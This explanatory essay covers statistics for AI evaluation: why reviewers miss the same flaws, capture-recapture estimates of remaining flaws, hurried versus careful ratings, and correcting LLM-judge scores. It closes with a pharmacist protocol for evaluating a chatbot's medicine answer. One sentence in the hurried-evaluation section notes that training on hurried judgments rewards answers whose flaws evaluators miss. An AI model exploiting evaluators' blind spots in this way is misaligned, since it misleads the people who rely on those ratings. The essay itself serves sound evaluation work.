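If each reviewer finds a flaw with probability *p*, and their misses are independent, the probability that all *k* reviewers miss it is

(1 − *p*)^*k*.

With *p* = 0.4, five reviewers would miss only 8% of flaws. But the formula assumes that every flaw is equally easy to find. Suppose instead that reviewers find half of the flaws with probability 0.75 and the other half with probability 0.05. Each reviewer still finds 40% on average, but adding reviewers now helps much less:

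| Reviewers | Missed by all, flaws equally hard | Missed by all, half easy and half hard |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 60% | 60% |
| 2 | 36% | 48% |
| 3 | 22% | 44% |
| 5 | 8% | 39% |
| 10 | 0.6% | 30% |

In the last column, the reviewers work separately, so they miss the same flaws only because those flaws are hard for all of them. Separating reviewers stops them from influencing each other but doesn't give them knowledge they all lack. After the second reviewer, a developer may gain more from a person with different training, or from a better list of considerations, than from a third similar reviewer.

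Like the AI reviewers of scientific papers, AI code reviewers in a small test tended to miss the same flaws. Zietsman (2026) planted one bug in each of five short programs. The bugs broke conventions in specialised fields such as aviation and medical coding. Four AI reviewers (Claude, OpenAI's Codex, Google's Gemini and Amazon Q) reviewed each program five times without a specification. In all 20 reviews of one program, they missed a bug that allowed a code for an external cause, such as a fall, as a patient's main diagnosis. Three of the four always missed another bug, which swapped the fuel reserves required for jet and piston aircraft. Claude said in all five of its reviews that the swapped values were correct.

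This is weak evidence that the reviewers miss the same bugs. Zietsman worked alone and chose bugs to test the idea, and Amazon Q uses an Anthropic model, as Claude does. If the four reviewers had missed bugs independently at their overall rates, there would have been about an 11% chance that at least one of the five bugs got past all four. The repeated reviews are more informative. In 19 of the 20 combinations of reviewer and program, the reviewer either caught the bug all five times or missed it all five times, so running the same model again would have added almost nothing.

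### Estimating what is left from the overlap

When two reviewers work independently, the overlap between their findings gives some indication of how much both missed. Biologists estimate animal populations in a similar way, using a method called capture–recapture. They mark the animals they catch, release them, and count how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. Eick and colleagues applied the method to software inspection in 1992.

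Suppose one reviewer finds 12 flaws, a second finds 10, and 6 are the same. The second reviewer found half of the first reviewer's flaws, so their detection rate is probably about 50%. Their 10 flaws are then about half of the total:

estimated total = 12 × 10 / 6 = 20.

Together the reviewers found 12 + 10 − 6 = 16 different flaws, so about 4 of the estimated 20 remain. The method needs only three counts, which *Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection* (2017) lists as the defects found by only the first inspector, only the second, and both. Here these are 6, 4 and 6.

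The estimate is very sensitive to the overlap. With 5 flaws in common, about 7 would remain, and with 7 in common, about 2. *Predicting Defect Content and Quality Assurance Effectiveness by Combining Expert Judgment* (2014) describes using the method to decide whether an inspection can stop, but sets a minimum of four inspectors for suitable estimates. Three flaws in a single medicine answer are far too few for the method. A developer could instead pool the counts from many answers that the same two people judged.

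The more serious problem is that flaws everyone overlooks don't affect the counts. If the program had 10 more flaws that neither reviewer could recognise, the counts would still be 12, 10 and 6, and the estimate would still be 4 remaining instead of 14. Flaws that are hard to find also make the estimate too low. If a program has 40 flaws, and each reviewer has a 75% chance of finding each of 20 flaws and a 5% chance of finding each of the other 20, each reviewer finds 16 on average, with about 11.3 in common. The estimated total is then 16 × 16 / 11.3 = 22.7. Together the reviewers have found about 20.7 different flaws, so the estimate is that 2 remain when there are really about 19.

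In Zietsman's experiment, Claude and Codex caught the same three bugs, so the formula gives 3 × 3 / 3 = 3 bugs in total and none remaining, although there were five.

Other errors push the estimate up. If the developer assigned the reviewers different perspectives, their findings would overlap less even if together they found nearly everything. False alarms also raise the estimate because usually only one reviewer reports each of them, so somebody has to remove them first. *Effective Automated Decision Support for Managing Crowdtesting* (2018) describes versions of the method that allow reviewers to differ in skill, flaws to differ in difficulty, or both. These versions can reduce the error, but they can't account for flaws that no reviewer could notice. It is therefore best to treat a high estimate as a warning but not to be reassured by a low one.

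### A few careful evaluations or many hurried ones

Suppose 40% of a chatbot's answers have a serious flaw, and evaluators never raise false alarms. The developer can pay for 5,000 minutes of work, enough for either 100 evaluations of 50 minutes with a detection rate of 0.8 or 1,000 evaluations of 5 minutes with a detection rate of 0.4.

| | 100 careful evaluations | 1,000 hurried evaluations |
| --- | --- | --- |
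| Expected share reported as flawed | 0.8 × 40% = 32% | 0.4 × 40% = 16% |
| Standard error | 4.7 points | 1.2 points |
| Distance from the true 40% | 8 points | 24 points |

The standard error of a reported share *r* from *n* evaluations is √(*r*(1 − *r*)/*n*). It measures how much the result would vary between samples of answers, but doesn't account for flaws that evaluators miss. With 10,000 hurried evaluations, the standard error would fall to 0.4 percentage points, but the expected result would still be 16%.

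A developer who knew the detection rates could divide the share each method found by its rate and get 40% from either. The hurried evaluations would then be the better choice, because their standard error would be 2.9 points instead of 5.8. In practice, the developer has to estimate the rates, for example from seeded errors. If the rate for hurried evaluations could be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.5, the corrected share could range from 53% to 32%. If the rate for careful ones could be from 0.7 to 0.9, the corrected share has a narrower range, from 46% to 36%.

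Hurried evaluations can also be better for comparing two systems. Suppose 40% of system A's answers and 30% of system B's are flawed. Careful evaluators of 100 answers from each system would report flaws in 32% and 24%, a gap of 8 points with a standard error of 6.3. Hurried evaluators of 1,000 answers from each would report flaws in 16% and 12%, a gap of 4 points with a standard error of 1.5. The hurried evaluators' result is much clearer evidence of a difference because the gap is larger relative to its standard error.

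But this works only if evaluators miss the same share of both systems' flaws. Hurried evaluators might catch two-fifths of A's flawed answers but only a fifth of B's, because B's flaws are mostly omissions. If A has flaws in 30% of its answers and B in 40%, the evaluation would report 12% for A and 8% for B. The worse system would look better, and more ratings would make the developer more confident in the wrong ranking. Training on hurried judgments could produce this difference, because it rewards answers whose flaws evaluators don't notice.

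### Correcting a cheap proxy

A developer can also combine a small number of careful evaluations with a cheap proxy. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, give a general method. To estimate an average, the developer takes the proxy's average on a large set of answers and subtracts its average error on the answers with expensive evaluations:

corrected average = average proxy score − average of (proxy score − expensive evaluation).

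*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) applies the same correction to LLM judges.

Suppose an LLM judge flags 25% of 10,000 answers. On 100 other answers, chosen at random, it flags 25 and careful evaluators flag 32. The corrected share is 25% − (25% − 32%) = 32%. The judge makes this estimate more precise than the 100 evaluations alone if it usually agrees with the evaluators. The standard error is

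√(variance of (proxy − evaluation)/*n* + variance of proxy/*N*),

where *n* is the number of expensive evaluations and *N* the number of answers with only a proxy score. If the evaluators flag 10 answers that the judge passes, and the judge flags 3 that they pass, the standard error is 3.6 points instead of 4.7. The developer would need about 171 careful evaluations to get the same precision without the judge, so the judge saves about 59 hours of work.

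However, the true share is 40%, and the method can't recover it. Let θ be the true share, *d* the evaluators' detection rate and *q* the share the proxy flags. With no false alarms by the evaluators, the expected result is

*q* − (*q* − *d*θ) = *d*θ = 0.8 × 40% = 32%.

The proxy's score cancels out, so the formula estimates what the evaluators would have reported if they had judged every answer. That estimate leaves out whatever they would have missed. Even a perfect judge that flagged the true 40% would appear to flag 8 points too many, and the formula would wrongly lower the figure to 32%. The formula also narrows the 95% confidence interval from 23–41% with the evaluators alone to 25–39%, which no longer includes the true value.

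*Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) describes a version that lets the developer reduce the proxy's weight. This helps when the proxy is poor, but the weighted proxy scores also cancel, so missed flaws still carry over fully into the result. With very few expensive evaluations, the corrected result can be less precise than one that ignores the proxy. In *No Free Lunch*, Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025) show that for the correction to improve precision when scores are normally distributed, the correlation between proxy and evaluation has to be at least 1/√(*n* − 2), which is 0.10 for 100 evaluations and 0.28 for 15. The software described in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) reports no such statistics for fewer than 15 evaluations.

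The basic formula requires a random sample of answers, so a developer who sends only low-confidence answers to people can't use those evaluations in it without adjustment.

Chew and Williams (2026) point out in *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels* that a majority vote doesn't remove a bias that the evaluators share. In their method, an expert re-examines a random subset of the evaluated answers, and the difference between the expert's verdicts and the original ones becomes a second correction. The expert can look more often at answers on which evaluators disagreed, as long as every answer has some known chance of selection. In simulations where the ordinary evaluations were informative, combining them with the expert's verdicts reduced the error by 10% to 17% compared with using the expert's verdicts alone.

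In the example, an expert might re-examine 25 of the 100 answers and find serious flaws in 2 that had passed. That raises the estimate by 8 points to 40%, although with only 25 answers the correction has a standard error of about 5 points. Chew and Williams define the truth as whatever verdict the expert procedure would give. If the expert never considers how long a patient will take the painkiller, the total still leaves out flaws related to that.

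### A protocol for the medicine answer

The following procedure uses two pharmacists, a critic model and, for some answers, a third pharmacist. Researchers have tested several of its parts separately, mostly on code, single sentences and medical cases, but not the whole procedure. If two pharmacists per answer cost too much, the second can judge only a random quarter of the answers.

1. Before seeing the answer, the two pharmacists separately list what it should contain. Each searches for the two medicines and invents three patients who might ask the question. One pharmacist lists the kidney warning and the effect on blood pressure. The other imagines someone with daily back pain and adds a lower dose for long-term use. They merge the lists and assign points. This step rests on judgment. The fault-tree experiments suggest why it is needed, but they didn't test it.

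2. Each pharmacist reads the answer alone, with an instruction to look for anything that could harm a patient and anything missing. The instruction rests on the security experiment with code reviewers. Applying it to omissions is a matter of judgment.

3. Each pharmacist checks every claim against the handbook, using whole pages and no AI verdicts, and finds the false sentence about blood pressure. They then reread the answer as each invented patient and notice the wrong dose for long-term use. Experiments support leaving out the verdicts. Using whole pages and rereading the answer rest on judgment.

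4. Each pharmacist records the flaws and a provisional score, and can't alter this record later. The developer uses it to measure how well an LLM judge agrees with people. Experiments support this use, because AI suggestions inflated the apparent quality of the AI. They don't show that judging first makes the final verdict more accurate.

5. A critic model reviews the answer without seeing the pharmacists' findings or any earlier score. Experiments support hiding both. The developer also picks a critic from a different model family than the chatbot and the LLM judge, for which the evidence is weak.

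6. The pharmacists accept or reject each critique in writing, with a reference to the handbook. Suppose the critic notes that the answer doesn't warn against taking a cold remedy containing the same painkiller, which neither pharmacist had listed, and also complains wrongly about the advice on food. They accept the first point and reject the second. Experiments on critiques give mixed support for this step. Requiring a reply to each critique is a judgment, meant to prevent pharmacists from ignoring them as the radiologists did.

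7. The pharmacists agree on a final list of flaws and score the answer. They add the cold remedy to the rubric and rescore earlier answers to the same question. The developer keeps a note of who found each flaw, and pools the two independent records across many answers to estimate how many flaws remain. The rescoring rests on judgment and the estimate on calculation, which gives a figure that is probably too low.

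8. A third pharmacist re-examines a random sample of the evaluated answers, including some that passed, with as much time as they need. The developer uses the differences to correct the average score. The case for this step is mathematical, since without it the missed flaws go straight into the corrected average. How many answers to re-examine is a judgment about cost, and the third pharmacist should preferably have a different background from the other two, such as years of work with kidney patients.
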